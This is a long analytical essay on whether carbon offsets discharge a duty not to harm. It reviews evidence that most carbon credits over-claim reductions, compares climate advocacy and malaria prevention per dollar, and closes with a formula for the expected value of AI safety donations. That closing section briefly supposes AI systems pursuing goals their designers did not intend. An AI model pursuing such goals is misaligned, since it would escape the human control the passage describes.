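Holly Lawford-Smith (2016), in *Climate Matters Pro Tanto, Does It Matter All-Things-Considered?*, challenges the second premise differently, arguing that Broome's assumption that people should do no injustice at all is too demanding. Ordinary shopping contributes to many harms besides climate change. A phone may contain minerals that finance a war, a shirt may come from a sweatshop, and cheap meat usually comes from animals kept in terrible conditions. Avoiding all of this might mean giving up one's job, friends and way of life. She concludes that people are morally required, at most, to minimise the injustice they do.

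If so, a person with limited money and willpower has to weigh emissions against every other injustice, and might do better to stop buying sweatshop clothes than to buy offsets. Lawford-Smith doubts that anyone can rank such different wrongs, since there is no common measure for harm to workers, animals and future generations. She therefore thinks people may often choose which injustices to tackle, as long as they do enough, and offsetting would be one acceptable choice.

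Broome replied in 2016 that each tonne does far more harm than it would cost the emitter to avoid, so very few rich people have any excuse. The average American emits 17.5 tonnes a year, which would cost $175 to offset at $10 per tonne and does about $3,240 of harm at $185 per tonne. Even if Lawford-Smith is right that nobody can avoid every injustice, someone who can afford $175 can hardly say that offsetting is too demanding, whatever they do about sweatshops.

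The reply is much weaker if genuine offsets are expensive. Suppose that preventive offsets don't count, as Barry and Cullity believe, and that permanently removing a tonne of CO2 costs $300. Offsetting a year's emissions would then cost $5,250, which is more than the estimated harm. Many Americans could reasonably call that a heavy burden, and it would compete with their other duties, as Lawford-Smith says. They could still cut out flights and Sunday drives, which would cost them little or even save them money.

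Cripps thinks that reducing one's own net emissions to zero may not be the main duty. She argues that because climate change is a harm people do together, an individual might respond better by helping to bring about collective action to stop it. Broome agrees that political action is the best way to solve the problem, but he regards it as a separate duty that doesn't excuse anyone's own emissions. The two duties can overlap. If a donation to a political campaign could be expected to prevent more emissions than the donor causes, it would do what Broome asks of a preventive offset, though with less certainty.

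## Whether purchased offsets cancel emissions

Broome's argument for offsetting works only if the offsets people buy cancel their emissions. Each carbon credit they buy should represent one tonne of CO2 equivalent that a project has removed from the air or kept out of it. Most of the credits researchers have checked represented far less. Credits from wind farms and efficient stoves, the two kinds of project Broome mainly recommends, did especially badly.

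### How a credit can fail

Prevention offsets, such as paying to protect a forest that farmers would have cleared, are harder to verify than removal offsets, such as growing trees or capturing CO2 with machines and burying it. The effect of prevention depends entirely on what would have happened without the payment, which nobody can observe.

Additionality is the condition that a reduction would not have happened without the payment. If a company is going to build a wind farm anyway because it expects to profit from the electricity, buying credits from it does not reduce emissions any further.

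A project earns credits for the difference between its emissions and a baseline, the developer's estimate of what emissions would have been without the project. If a developer predicts that farmers will clear 100 hectares of a forest when they would have cleared 20, protecting the forest earns five times as many credits as it should. Some developers have raised their own baselines. For example, chemical plants in Russia abruptly produced more waste gas once they could earn credits for destroying it.

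Emissions can also move elsewhere, which researchers call leakage. If a landowner accepts money to spare 100 trees and the timber company fells 70 in another forest instead, the payment has saved only 30. *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi, 2025), a review of research on offsets, reports that estimates of leakage through the timber market are typically above 70%. Yet of 86 forest projects in Colombia, Indonesia and Peru, 29 claimed no leakage and 28 deducted a median of only 6% for it.

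Finally, the storage may not be permanent. A forest that absorbs a tonne of CO2 and burns down 30 years later has only delayed the warming. Certifiers hold back some credits as insurance against fires, but a study of 57 forest projects found that developers still received 26.5% more credits than the risks justified. Of 174 tree-planting organisations, only 18% mentioned monitoring their trees after planting, so many losses may go unnoticed.

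### What evaluations have found

The broadest evaluation is by Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*. They combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects. Each study compared projects with something that could stand in for the missing payment, such as similar land outside the project, households without the new stove, or the same factory before it could sell credits. For each type of project they then calculated:

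share of credits that are real = reduction that researchers estimate ÷ reduction that the credits claim

The projects that Probst and colleagues reviewed had received 972 million credits, about a fifth of all those ever issued. Probably only about 16% of these credits represented real emission reductions. The share was 68% for plants that destroy HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is a by-product of chemical manufacturing. Probst and colleagues counted the share as zero for wind farms in China and managed forests in the United States, because the studies of those projects found no statistically significant reduction.

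A study of 1,494 Chinese wind farms with credit funding found no evidence that they were less profitable than farms built without it, and income from credits is often small compared with income from electricity. Still, the estimate of zero for wind farms doesn't prove that credits never helped to build one. The overall figure of 16% could be too high, because it doesn't account for forest fires or for two parties claiming the same reduction. But it covers only six types of project, so it isn't a reliable estimate for every credit on sale today.

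Efficient stoves should save wood and so leave more carbon in forests. Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya (2024), in *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies*, recalculated the savings of 51 stove projects and found that the projects had received about nine times too many credits. Developers overestimated how often people used the new stoves, underestimated how often they used the old ones, and exaggerated the effect of wood collection on forests. In a randomised trial in India, 40% of the households that received a new stove also kept using the old one, and their firewood use didn't fall significantly.

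Projects that metered fuel use did much better, receiving only about 1.5 times as many credits as they should have. This is the best evidence that a cheap prevention offset can work, though Gill-Wiehl and colleagues didn't test whether families would have bought better stoves anyway.

Forest protection is the most thoroughly studied type of offset. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations of 44 tropical forest projects. The evaluations compared each project with unprotected land that was similar in features such as elevation and forest cover. Thirty-six projects slowed deforestation, but together the 44 claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations estimated, with a 95% range of 5.4 to 26.5. Without the nine projects that issued the most credits, the ratio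 falls to about 4.

Developers often compared their forests with land easier to reach. One project in Peru was on average 25.5 hours' travel from healthcare, while its comparison area was 13.8 hours away. Since farmers and loggers can clear accessible land more easily, the comparison exaggerated the threat to the project. The University of Cambridge stresses in its account of the research that "bad credits" don't necessarily mean bad projects, since many of the forests did benefit.

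Sellers of forest credits object that outside researchers miss local threats, such as disputes over who owns the land. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, tested this objection on 23 projects that had together claimed 3.9 times too much, although five had claimed less than they achieved. They calculated how strongly a hidden threat would have to affect both deforestation and the choice of project sites to explain the gap. A hidden factor as influential as accessibility, the strongest known one, would still leave 13 projects with excessive claims, and one three times as influential would leave six. Hidden threats might therefore explain the excess at some projects, but they are unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

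### Reforms since the scandals

Verra and Gold Standard, the two largest certifiers, no longer register new wind and solar projects in most countries, but they still issue credits from old ones. A newer certifier, the Global Carbon Council, accepts wind and solar projects.

Under new rules for forests, independent data providers set the baseline from past deforestation across a whole region. This removes a major source of bias, because developers can't choose a comparison area that favors their project. But the baseline is still a forecast, and deforestation in regions without projects has differed from such forecasts by as much as 100%. Swinfield and colleagues would instead issue credits only after comparing each project with similar unprotected land over the same years. The University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* reports major delays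 in introducing the new rules.

The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, a standards body, has approved 36 crediting methods under its Core Carbon Principles, according to Green.earth's *Integrity focus shapes carbon credit market valuations in 2025*. Carbon Pulse's *Quality-tagged carbon credit prices triple year-on-year in Q1* (2026) reports that credits with the council's label cost more than three times as much in the first quarter of 2026 as in 2025. The higher price is evidence that buyers want the label, but it doesn't show that the reductions are real.

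### Buying enough credits for a lifetime

The average credit cost $6.10 in 2025, according to Sylvera, a company that rates credits. MSCI's *Carbon Credits Come of Age in 2025* gives a lower average of $3.50, and $6.80 for higher-rated credits. If only 16% of credits are real, someone with lifetime emissions of 1,200 tonnes would need:

1,200 ÷ 0.16 = 7,500 credits

At $6.10 each, these would cost $45,750. The table repeats the calculation for other real shares at the same price, although actual prices vary by project type.

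| Credits bought | Share that is real | Credits needed | Cost at $6.10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every credit real | 100% | 1,200 | $7,320 |
| HFC-23 destruction | 68% | 1,760 | $10,700 |
| Forest protection, Probst and colleagues | 25% | 4,860 | $29,600 |
| All types studied, Probst and colleagues | 16% | 7,500 | $45,750 |
| Efficient stoves | 11% | 11,100 | $67,800 |
| Forest protection, Swinfield and colleagues | 9% | 12,840 | $78,300 |
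| Wind farms in China | none detected | no number is enough | – |

Buying extra credits is reliable only if they fail independently. If each of 7,500 credits had its own 16% chance of being real, the buyer would almost certainly get between 1,100 and 1,300 real ones. But credits from the same type of project depend on the same rules and assumptions, so they tend to fail together. If all 7,500 came from one project type and were either all real or all worthless, the buyer would have a 16% chance of cancelling 7,500 tonnes and an 84% chance of cancelling nothing.

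The expected reduction is still 1,200 tonnes, which might satisfy someone who cares only about expected harm, but they would have to know that 16% is the right probability for the credits on offer. If developers would have built all the wind farms anyway, buying six times as many credits still cancels no emissions.

Extra credits help when the losses are partial and predictable. *Carbon storage portfolios for the transition to net zero* (2025) considers mixtures of forestry, biochar (charcoal that stores carbon) and underground storage. If a mainly forest portfolio keeps 0.55 to 0.75 tonnes of every tonne stored, buying another 0.3 to 0.8 tonnes of removal per tonne can make up for the loss. Mixing project types also makes it less likely that one mistake will ruin the whole purchase.

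### The price of durable removal

Durable removal, which stores CO2 for centuries or longer, avoids many of these problems but costs far more. According to Sylvera, buyers who ordered high-quality removals in advance paid about $180 per tonne. Its report *The State of Carbon Credits 2025* (2026) gives an average of $160 for advance deals announced in 2025. At those prices, removing 1,200 tonnes would cost $192,000 to $216,000, compared with $7,320 for 1,200 credits at the average price. *What the Carbon Price Tag Tells Us* (2026), by the market consultancy Commodity Inside, reports a wider gap, from under $1 for a generic forest credit to $320 or more for capturing CO2 directly from the air.

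These prices weaken Broome's claim that people can fulfil the duty for a few hundred dollars a year. Removing the 17.5 tonnes that the average American emits each year would cost $2,800 to $3,150, nearly as much as the $3,240 of harm those emissions do at $185 per tonne. Prices may not fall soon. LSE's *CDR prices and the challenge of emissions trading system integration* (2026) finds that most removal methods get barely cheaper, or more expensive, as capacity grows.

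Very little durable removal is also available to buy. State of CDR (2026), a report on carbon dioxide removal, estimates that newer methods such as biochar and direct air capture could remove 8 million tonnes a year by 2030, counting plants already operating or under construction. That would cover the yearly emissions of about 460,000 Americans.

Credits for removing carbon can also be unreliable. *Carbon credit markets*, in 10 New Insights in Climate Science, reports that tree-planting and soil projects overestimate how much carbon they store and often would have happened without the credits. Underground storage also needs to be verified. At Norway's Sleipner gas field, faulty equipment led the operators to overreport the CO2 they stored by about 30% between 2017 and 2021.

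### Removing carbon dioxide years later

Even fully effective carbon removal can come too late to prevent much of the harm. Burke and colleagues calculate that if a tonne of CO2 is removed after 25 years in the air, half of its expected damage has already been done, according to the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *Study links past emissions to trillions in future economic damages*.

This seems to conflict with their estimate that a tonne emitted in 1990 had done less than a tenth of its damage by 2020. The half probably includes future losses that removal can no longer prevent, because a country that has grown more slowly for 25 years stays poorer even after the CO2 is gone.

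Deaths from heat don't compound in this way, so delay matters less for them. In Bressler's lower 2025 projection, a 25-year delay would leave at most about an eighth of the deaths. The finding that half the damage remains therefore depends on how long warming's effect on economic growth lasts, which economists dispute.

Removals that people order years in advance have the same problem as slow-growing trees, which is delay. Prevention can act much sooner, since a stove that actually saves wood does so from its first use. By Burke and colleagues' figures, someone who waits 25 years could remove two tonnes for each tonne emitted and prevent as much total damage as the original tonne would cause. But people who lost income in the meantime would still have lost it.

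## What the same money does in climate advocacy or malaria prevention

The $6,000 that Stefánsson gives as the price of offsetting an American's lifetime emissions comes from the philosopher William MacAskill. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, had guessed that the rainforest charity Cool Earth could prevent a tonne of emissions for $1.34. In his 2015 book *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill raised this to $5 to allow for errors. At that price, offsetting 1,200 tonnes costs $6,000, or about 20 cents a day over a lifetime. By 2021 most serious sellers were charging about $15 per tonne, according to Stefánsson, which would bring the total to $18,000. Forest protection has also usually achieved less than its sellers claimed.

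If offsets worked as well as MacAskill expected, $6,000 spent on them would prevent 1,200 tonnes of emissions and save about 200 days of life, at Broome's rate of 4 hours of life per tonne. On Broome's assumptions about malaria, the same money spent on preventing it would save about 36 years of life. Some evaluators of climate charities think that $6,000 spent on political advocacy could prevent 20,000 tonnes or more, which would save at least nine years of life at Broome's rate.

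### How evaluators estimate a cost per tonne

The case for climate advocacy depends on the claim that a donation to it cuts emissions far more than spending the same money on direct reductions. Philanthropy makes up only about 0.5% of all climate spending, according to Johannes Ackva, who manages the climate fund at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving (interview quoted in Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report*, 2025). A charity that improves how governments spend the rest might therefore achieve more than one that plants trees.

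Evaluators estimate the effect with a short formula:

expected tonnes per dollar = tonnes the policy would avert × change in its probability ÷ charity's cost

Suppose a law would avert 100 million tonnes of emissions, and a charity raises the law's chance of passing from 40% to 41% by spending $2 million. The expected reduction is 1 million tonnes, at $2 per tonne. The charity's work will most probably make no difference, but it has a 1% chance of averting all 100 million tonnes.

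Estimates for new technologies need more steps. In *How We Think about Expected Impact in Climate Philanthropy*, Ackva, Phelan and colleagues (2023) start with the public money that advocacy might bring in. They estimate how much faster this money would make a technology cheaper, how much more of it people would then build, and how much CO2 that would avoid. Their favourite example is solar power. Germany's early subsidies looked like a very expensive way to cut emissions, but they helped make solar panels cheap everywhere, and more than 95% of the resulting cuts will occur outside Germany.

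### An activist campaign worked through

Stein and Huynh (2021) published their inputs in unusual detail in *Fighting Climate Change with Progressive Activism in the US*. They worked for Giving Green, which began by evaluating offsets in 2019 and now recommends climate charities that try to change policy, technology or markets.

They considered two kinds of bill before the US Congress. A modest one with support from both parties would avert 160 million tonnes between 2022 and 2030, while an ambitious one backed by progressives would avert 3,200 million. They assumed that a progressive bill has a chance of passing only about once a decade, when Democrats control the presidency and both houses of Congress, and that bipartisan bills come up more often. They based the cost on the 2015 to 2020 revenue of the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, which their results imply was about $24.5 million.

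In their realistic scenario, activism makes the progressive bill 5 percentage points more likely to pass and each bipartisan bill 1 point more likely, with 2.5 bipartisan bills for every progressive one:

(3,200 million × 0.05) + (160 million × 0.01 × 2.5) = 164 million tonnes

Dividing by $24.5 million gives 6.7 tonnes per dollar, or $0.15 per tonne.

| Scenario | Change in progressive bill's chance | Change in each bipartisan bill's chance | Tonnes averted per dollar | Tonnes averted by $6,000 |
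|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very pessimistic | +0.5 points | −5 points | −0.96 | −5,800 |
| Pessimistic | +0.5 points | none | 0.65 | 3,900 |
| Realistic | +5 points | +1 point | 6.70 | 40,200 |
| Optimistic | +10 points | +5 points | 13.72 | 82,300 |

In the very pessimistic scenario, activists make climate policy so divisive that bipartisan bills fail, and emissions rise. Stein and Huynh consider this highly unlikely and know of no case in which progressive pressure defeated a bipartisan climate bill.

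The estimate is almost proportional to how much activism improves the progressive bill's chances, because that bill accounts for 160 million of the 164 million expected tonnes. The cost rises from $0.15 to $1.23 per tonne if the improvement is 0.5 percentage points instead of 5, but it barely changes if the improvement for bipartisan bills is 0.01 points instead of 1.

The 5 points are a judgement that Stein and Huynh call highly subjective. Most of the insiders they interviewed thought the bill's climate provisions would not have existed without groups like Sunrise. That is evidence that activism mattered, but it doesn't show whether the right number is 5 points or 1. In Stein and Huynh's 5,000 simulations, the median was 4.3 tonnes per dollar and 90% of the results lay between −0.1 and 22.7. But they also chose the ranges for the simulations, so the spread reflects their own uncertainty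 and isn't independent evidence of how wrong they might be.

Later events also showed how much the tonnage could change. Congress dropped a programme to reward power companies for switching to clean energy, which had supplied 92% of the progressive bill's expected reductions. With only the remaining 8%, the realistic cost would be about $1.46 per tonne. The bill that passed in 2022, the Inflation Reduction Act, contained other climate measures that Stein and Huynh hadn't counted, so its true effect was larger than that 8%. Giving Green now warns that the estimate in *Activism* (2021), its summary of the analysis, may no longer be accurate.

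### Estimates for Clean Air Task Force and other groups

In *Climate recommendations in EA*, an online post from early 2022, Giving Green listed its best estimates for five groups: $0.22 per tonne for the Sunrise Movement, $0.54 for Evergreen Collaborative, $0.66 for Carbon180, $0.73 for the Green New Deal Network and $3.14 for Rewiring America. It advised readers to compare only the orders of magnitude. One commenter found the Sunrise figure extremely implausible, arguing that the movement and its chapters had opposed nearly all the most important policies for cutting emissions. Giving Green replied that most of the publicised opposition came from local chapters, which don't speak for the national organisation, and that it was not recommending Sunrise at the time.

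The most widely quoted figures are for Clean Air Task Force, an American nonprofit that promotes technologies few others campaign for, such as advanced nuclear reactors and geothermal wells drilled into extremely hot rock. In 2018, Founders Pledge estimated that the group's future work would avert emissions for $0.29 per tonne, with an optimistic figure of $0.03 and a pessimistic one of $5.50. At those rates, $6,000 would avert about 20,700 tonnes, with a range from 1,100 to 200,000.

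Founders Pledge separately estimated $0.11 per tonne for one past success, the group's work on 45Q, an American tax credit for capturing and storing CO2. Founders Pledge assumed a 50% chance that the credit would have no effect, and that the cost of carbon capture would fall by about 10% each time global capacity doubled, a much slower fall than for solar panels.

A commenter on the same post objected that the credit might raise emissions, because coal plants that install capture equipment can claim it, and some of them would otherwise close and be replaced by wind farms. At the $85 per tonne that Clean Air Task Force wanted, a plant capturing 80% of its CO2 would receive about 6.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, which could be enough to keep it open. The commenter pointed to a plant in North Dakota whose new owner called the tax credits essential.

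Whether such a plant raises or lowers emissions depends on what would have happened without the credit. A coal plant emits about 1 kg of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. Capturing 80% saves 0.8 kg if the plant would have run anyway, but adds 0.2 kg if a wind farm would have replaced it. The credit therefore raises emissions from coal power only if more than 80% of the subsidised electricity comes from plants that would have closed. If the equipment captured only 40%, the threshold would fall to 40%. (This leaves out the extra oil that companies extract by pumping captured CO2 into old wells, which makes the credit look worse.)

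Giving Green replied that the credit would keep few coal plants running, and that the credit's real purpose was to develop carbon capture for industries such as cement. But Giving Green accepted that part of the range of possible effects is probably negative. Ackva replied that none of Founders Pledge's grants depended on the estimate and called such cost-effectiveness analyses "clearly wrong". He uses them to explain how a charity might have an effect, not to decide how much to give it.

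Both evaluators have since moved away from publishing such numbers. In its latest evaluation, *Clean Air Task Force*, Giving Green still ranks the group among its top climate nonprofits but declines to estimate a cost per tonne because the inputs are too uncertain. Its *Eager to Measure the Impact of Your Climate Donation?* describes cost-effectiveness models as useful for testing assumptions but "not crystal balls".

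Giving Green recently estimated that rerouting flights to avoid making contrails (thin clouds behind aircraft that trap heat) costs about $1.75 per tonne of CO2 equivalent, up from an earlier figure of under $1. This is the cost of the rerouting itself, which a charity might persuade airlines to pay, so it is not an estimate of what a donation achieves.

### Who deserves the credit

Many groups usually campaign for the same law, so anyone using the formula may credit one group with the work of all. Stein and Huynh estimated the effect of progressive activism as a whole but counted only the Sunrise Movement's revenue as its cost. They calculate that if the whole movement spent ten times as much, the cost would be $1.49 per tonne, which they point out is still cheap.

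Picking successful groups causes a similar error. Stein and Huynh chose Sunrise because it was one of the most successful climate groups of recent years, but a donor in 2015 could not have known which group would succeed. If only one in ten similar groups has any influence, the donor must fund ten to get one Sunrise, and the cost per tonne rises tenfold again. With both corrections, the realistic estimate would be about $15 per tonne, the same as an ordinary offset in 2021. The solar example has this problem too. Germany's subsidies were very successful, but the American government spent $684 million on eight projects to capture CO2 from coal plants, and none succeeded.

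Ackva and colleagues try to avoid this error by scoring each charity on features they expect to matter, such as its strategy, its staff, the region where it works and how little money its field receives, rather than extrapolating from past victories. This is a better method, though they still have to judge how much each feature matters, partly from past cases.

The formula also gives a group's average effect per dollar, while a donor needs to know what the next dollar will do. Clean Air Task Force's revenue grew from almost $20 million in 2020 to $46.7 million in 2023. Giving Green reports that the rapid growth caused internal strain and fundraising trouble, and that several key technical staff left. Giving Green still thinks the task force could use more money effectively.

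The next dollar also achieves nothing extra if another donor would have given it. Ackva and colleagues say it is often hard to tell whether a grant has a 20% or a 60% chance of being additional. Occasionally it is clearer, as when Breakthrough Energy, the largest funder of energy innovation policy, closed its policy programme in March 2025. Within a month, Founders Pledge gave $3.5 million to keep former staff working. Few others were likely to replace so large a donor that quickly.

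The price per tonne also covers only the charity's spending. If a campaign wins a tax credit of $85 per tonne, taxpayers pay the $85. This may still be a good use of public money, since $85 is less than half of Rennert and colleagues' estimate of the harm from a tonne. But if the government paid for the credit by cutting foreign aid, the donation could do more harm than good. A commenter on *Cost-effectiveness of climate change interventions* defended leaving out public costs, noting that the estimates also omit benefits such as cleaner air and that evaluators of health charities ignore many side effects.

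### When governments reverse a policy

A law averts emissions only while it remains in force. Suppose a law is expected to avert 10 million tonnes a year for ten years. If a new government repeals it after three, it averts 30 million tonnes instead of 100 million, and the cost per tonne more than triples.

In July 2025, Congress cut much of the Inflation Reduction Act's funding for renewable energy. *This Moment in Climate Action* (Ackva, Yang and colleagues, 2025) says that one of the climate movement's failures was to overestimate support for climate policy, but it names the head of Clean Air Task Force among the leaders who judged that support correctly.

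Founders Pledge deals with this problem partly by spreading its grants. It gave nearly $40 million in 2025, including money for work in Europe and Asia, where the political risks are at least partly independent of those in the United States. More than half went to DEPLOY/US, an organisation that supports conservative climate groups, because Republicans, once in power, are likely to undo policies that only Democrats support. Giving Green similarly funds many technologies. It said in reply to the criticism in *Nuclear power advocacy* that grants specifically for nuclear power make up only 1–2% of its portfolio.

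Founders Pledge also argues that support for new technologies lasts longer than support for mature ones. The 2025 law kept tax credits for several new technologies and preserved the Loan Programs Office, which lends public money to energy projects. Founders Pledge had given $1 million to help eight conservative groups defend the office, and it counts the office's survival as a success. But the energy secretary praised the office as an efficient way to fund energy security, so it might have survived without the grant. Even when a campaign succeeds, nobody can observe how much a donation changed its chances.

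### An uncertainty of 3,000 times

Ackva and colleagues estimate how far off a cost per tonne might be by multiplying the uncertainty at each step. They allow a factor of 3 for whether someone else would have funded the work, 10 for whether it changes policy, 10 for how well the policy works and 10 for its effects in other countries:

3 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 3,000

The true cost of a tonne estimated at $0.30 could therefore be anywhere from less than a cent to more than $15. That range runs from the best possible case to the worst. If each factor is a 90% range and the errors are independent, they will rarely all fall at the same extreme, but the combined 90% range would still be roughly 60-fold. The 2018 estimate for Clean Air Task Force ranged from $0.03 to $5.50, or about 180-fold.

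Ackva and colleagues think donors can still compare climate charities with one another, because many of the uncertainties affect them equally. They imagine one group promoting carbon removal in Europe and another promoting geothermal energy in the United States. Nobody knows exactly how effective lobbying is, but if it is less effective than expected, both groups achieve less. The geothermal group did better in 91% of their simulations, even though the effect of either group was very uncertain.

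This is a reasonable way to choose between two climate charities, but it doesn't help compare a climate charity with malaria prevention, because handing out mosquito nets doesn't depend on lobbying or the price of geothermal power. That comparison needs an absolute estimate, and both evaluators have stopped trusting those.

### What malaria prevention does

Broome compares spending $10 on carbon offsets with giving it to a malaria charity recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. He assumes that saving a life from malaria costs at most $5,000 and adds 30 years, or 262,800 hours. Ten dollars then pays for one five-hundredth of a life, or about 526 hours, compared with 4 hours if it buys one tonne of offsets. Malaria prevention therefore saves about 130 times as much life, or 66 times as much at MacAskill's offset price of $5 per tonne.

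Stefánsson reaches the same ranking with assumptions more favourable to offsets. He grants that offsetting an American's lifetime emissions might save up to seven years of life, Broome's highest estimate. He uses GiveWell's 2021 estimate of $3,000 to $5,000 per life saved, so a $6,000 donation saves one or two people. Most would be children under five in sub-Saharan Africa, who would gain over 57 years each. Even at $5,000 per life, the donation saves about 68 years of life, nearly ten times as many as the offsets.

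Hiller makes a similar comparison in *A “Famine, Affluence, and Morality” for Climate Change?*. He takes the philosopher Peter Singer's highest estimate of the cost of saving a life, $2,000, and Nolt's estimate that an average American's lifetime emissions gravely harm up to two people. On these figures, failing to give $4,000 allows as much harm as a lifetime of emissions causes. Since giving up $4,000 is far easier than living without emissions, Hiller concludes that people who want to do the most good should worry about donating first.

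At $5,000 per life, the $4,000 becomes $10,000, which is still much easier to give up than a lifetime of driving and heating. But the comparison with offsets becomes close, because on Nolt's figures 1,200 tonnes of emissions gravely harm between 0.7 and 1.3 people, while $6,000 given to a malaria charity saves 1.2 lives. The large advantage that Broome and Stefánsson find therefore depends on Nolt's estimate being too high. The estimate probably is too high, since Nolt didn't defend the number of victims he assumed.

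The evidence for malaria prevention is also much stronger than the evidence for climate advocacy. Researchers can give nets or medicine to some villages and not others and compare the number of deaths, but they can't observe how Congress would have voted without the Sunrise Movement.

### How much leverage would be enough

For climate giving to match malaria prevention, a tonne must cost no more than:

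life saved per tonne × cost of saving a life ÷ life gained per person saved

On Broome's figures, the required price is 4 × $5,000 ÷ 262,800, or just under 8 cents per tonne. To match malaria prevention, climate giving would have to avert 13 tonnes per dollar, about 66 times as many as MacAskill's $5 offsets. The required price would be about 5 cents if malaria prevention cost $3,000 per life saved, and 12 cents if it cost $8,000.

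The table shows what $6,000 would achieve at different prices. It uses Broome's 4 hours per tonne and the lower death rate from Bressler's 2025 model.

| Use of $6,000 | Tonnes averted | Years of life saved | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offsets at $5 per tonne, all real | 1,200 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Clean Air Task Force, pessimistic ($5.50) | 1,100 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Clean Air Task Force, central ($0.29) | 20,700 | 9 | 2.8 |
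| Activism, realistic ($0.15) | 40,200 | 18 | 5.5 |
| Clean Air Task Force, optimistic ($0.03) | 200,000 | 91 | 27 |
| Malaria prevention at $5,000 per life | – | 36 | 1.2 |

On the central estimate, a gift to Clean Air Task Force prevents more than twice as many deaths as a gift to a malaria charity but saves only a quarter as many years of life. Combining Broome's and Bressler's figures gives about three years of life lost per climate death, compared with 30 per malaria death. The three-year figure is probably too low, but years of life are still the better unit here because malaria mainly kills young children and heat mainly kills old people.

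In the discussion of *Cost-effectiveness of climate change interventions*, Bressler used his 2021 rate of one death per 4,434 tonnes to calculate that Clean Air Task Force could prevent a death for $1,286, with a range from $133 to $24,387. At the lower rate in his 2025 model, the central cost rises to about $2,100, still well below $5,000, and the range becomes $220 to $40,200.

The next table shows the highest price per tonne at which climate giving would match malaria prevention, under several ways of counting the harm.

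| Harm counted per tonne | Price per tonne needed | Leverage needed over $5 offsets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours of life (Broome) | $0.08 | 66 times |
| 12 hours (Bressler's lower 2025 rate, ten years per death) | $0.23 | 22 times |
| 30 hours (Broome's 4, plus 26 from air pollution) | $0.57 | 9 times |
| 0.000137 deaths (Bressler's lower 2025 rate) | $0.68 | 7 times |
| 0.000393 deaths (Bressler's higher 2025 rate) | $1.97 | 2.5 times |

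The 26 hours for air pollution come from *Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund might be more cost-effective*, which reverses Broome's ranking. It estimates that the fund saves about 3.3 times as much healthy life per dollar as GiveWell's top charities, with a range of about a sixth as much to 30 times as much. The central estimate combines 3.41 tonnes averted per dollar, from the 2018 analysis of Clean Air Task Force, with 84 hours of healthy life per tonne. The fund would save about a sixth as much life per dollar as GiveWell's charities if the figure were Broome's 4 hours per tonne, and slightly more than them if it were 30.

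Cleaner air could therefore decide the comparison, and the benefit is real because smoke from burning fuel kills people today. But the 26 hours are an average, calculated by dividing all the harm from fossil-fuel pollution by all the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Closing a coal plant near Delhi would save far more life per tonne than the average, while fixing a methane leak in an empty part of Texas would save very little. Much of Clean Air Task Force's work would also cut emissions decades from now, when the air may be cleaner anyway.

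### Attitudes to risk

A donor who cares only about the expected result should average the tonnes averted per dollar, not the cost per tonne. If the three 2018 scenarios for Clean Air Task Force are equally likely, their estimates of 33, 3.4 and 0.2 tonnes per dollar average about 12, almost as many as the 13 needed to match malaria prevention on Broome's figures. But nine-tenths of that average comes from the optimistic scenario. If the probabilities are instead 10% for the optimistic scenario, 60% for the middle one and 30% for the pessimistic one, the average falls to about 5.5 tonnes per dollar, less than half the 13 needed.

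Ackva argues that uncertainty alone is no reason to avoid a donation, because the chance of a very large success counts as much as the chance of failure. That is right for someone maximising expected good if the probability of the large success is realistic. But the probabilities in these estimates are mostly guesses, and evaluators are more likely to investigate charities that already look promising.

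The comparison also sets a cautious estimate against a more speculative one. A commenter on *Cost-effectiveness of climate change interventions* points out that GiveWell avoids highly uncertain programmes, while the estimates for Clean Air Task Force accept a long chain of uncertain effects. A fairer comparison would be with a speculative health charity, which could also use a small budget to influence much larger sums. Suppose a group spent $100,000 for a 1% chance of persuading governments to add $100 million to malaria programmes. It would raise $1 million in expectation, ten times its cost. If those programmes save a life for every $5,000, the group's donors would spend $500 per expected life saved.

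On present evidence, malaria prevention is the better use of $6,000 for someone who wants to save as much life as possible, unless they have good reason to count the larger benefits from cleaner air. Advocacy is probably a much better way to reduce emissions than offsets, though any particular gift is far less certain to reduce them. Whether a donor may give to malaria prevention or advocacy instead of offsetting is a separate question of justice.

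### Larger sums

The ranking could reverse for a government, which has far more money to spend. Broome estimates that eradicating malaria would take a few hundred billion dollars, while dealing with climate change would take tens of trillions. A government's first $10 should go to malaria, but once it has bought nets for the people most at risk, each further life costs more to save, until cutting emissions does more good. Hiller likewise thinks that $10,000 does more good against malaria, while $10 trillion might do more against climate change. Some aid meets present needs and also protects people from climate change, such as a deeper well that helps a village through later droughts.

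Hiller argues that someone who gives even a small sum to climate causes because of the small chance of a climate catastrophe should look for the best way to reduce catastrophic risks of every kind, including nuclear war and pandemics. Cutting emissions, Hiller adds, may not be the best way.

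## How the expected benefit of an AI safety donation is estimated

Donors also try to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems might become more capable than people and pursue goals their designers did not intend, or someone might use them to create a deadly virus. Donations to AI safety pay for research on keeping AI systems under human control, for policy work, and for training people to do either.

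Most estimates of what such a donation achieves use one multiplication:

expected lives saved = donation × reduction in the probability of catastrophe per dollar × lives at stake

The formula resembles the one for climate advocacy. The number of people now alive is well known. The reduction in probability per dollar is much harder to estimate, and most researchers assume a value or take one from another field.

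### An illustrative case

Suppose that spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. Each dollar then lowers it by 10⁻¹⁴. A donation of $6,000, MacAskill's price for offsetting an American's lifetime emissions, lowers it by 6 × 10⁻¹¹, or about 1 in 17 billion. With 8 billion people alive, the expected benefit is:

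6 × 10⁻¹¹ × 8 billion = 0.48 lives

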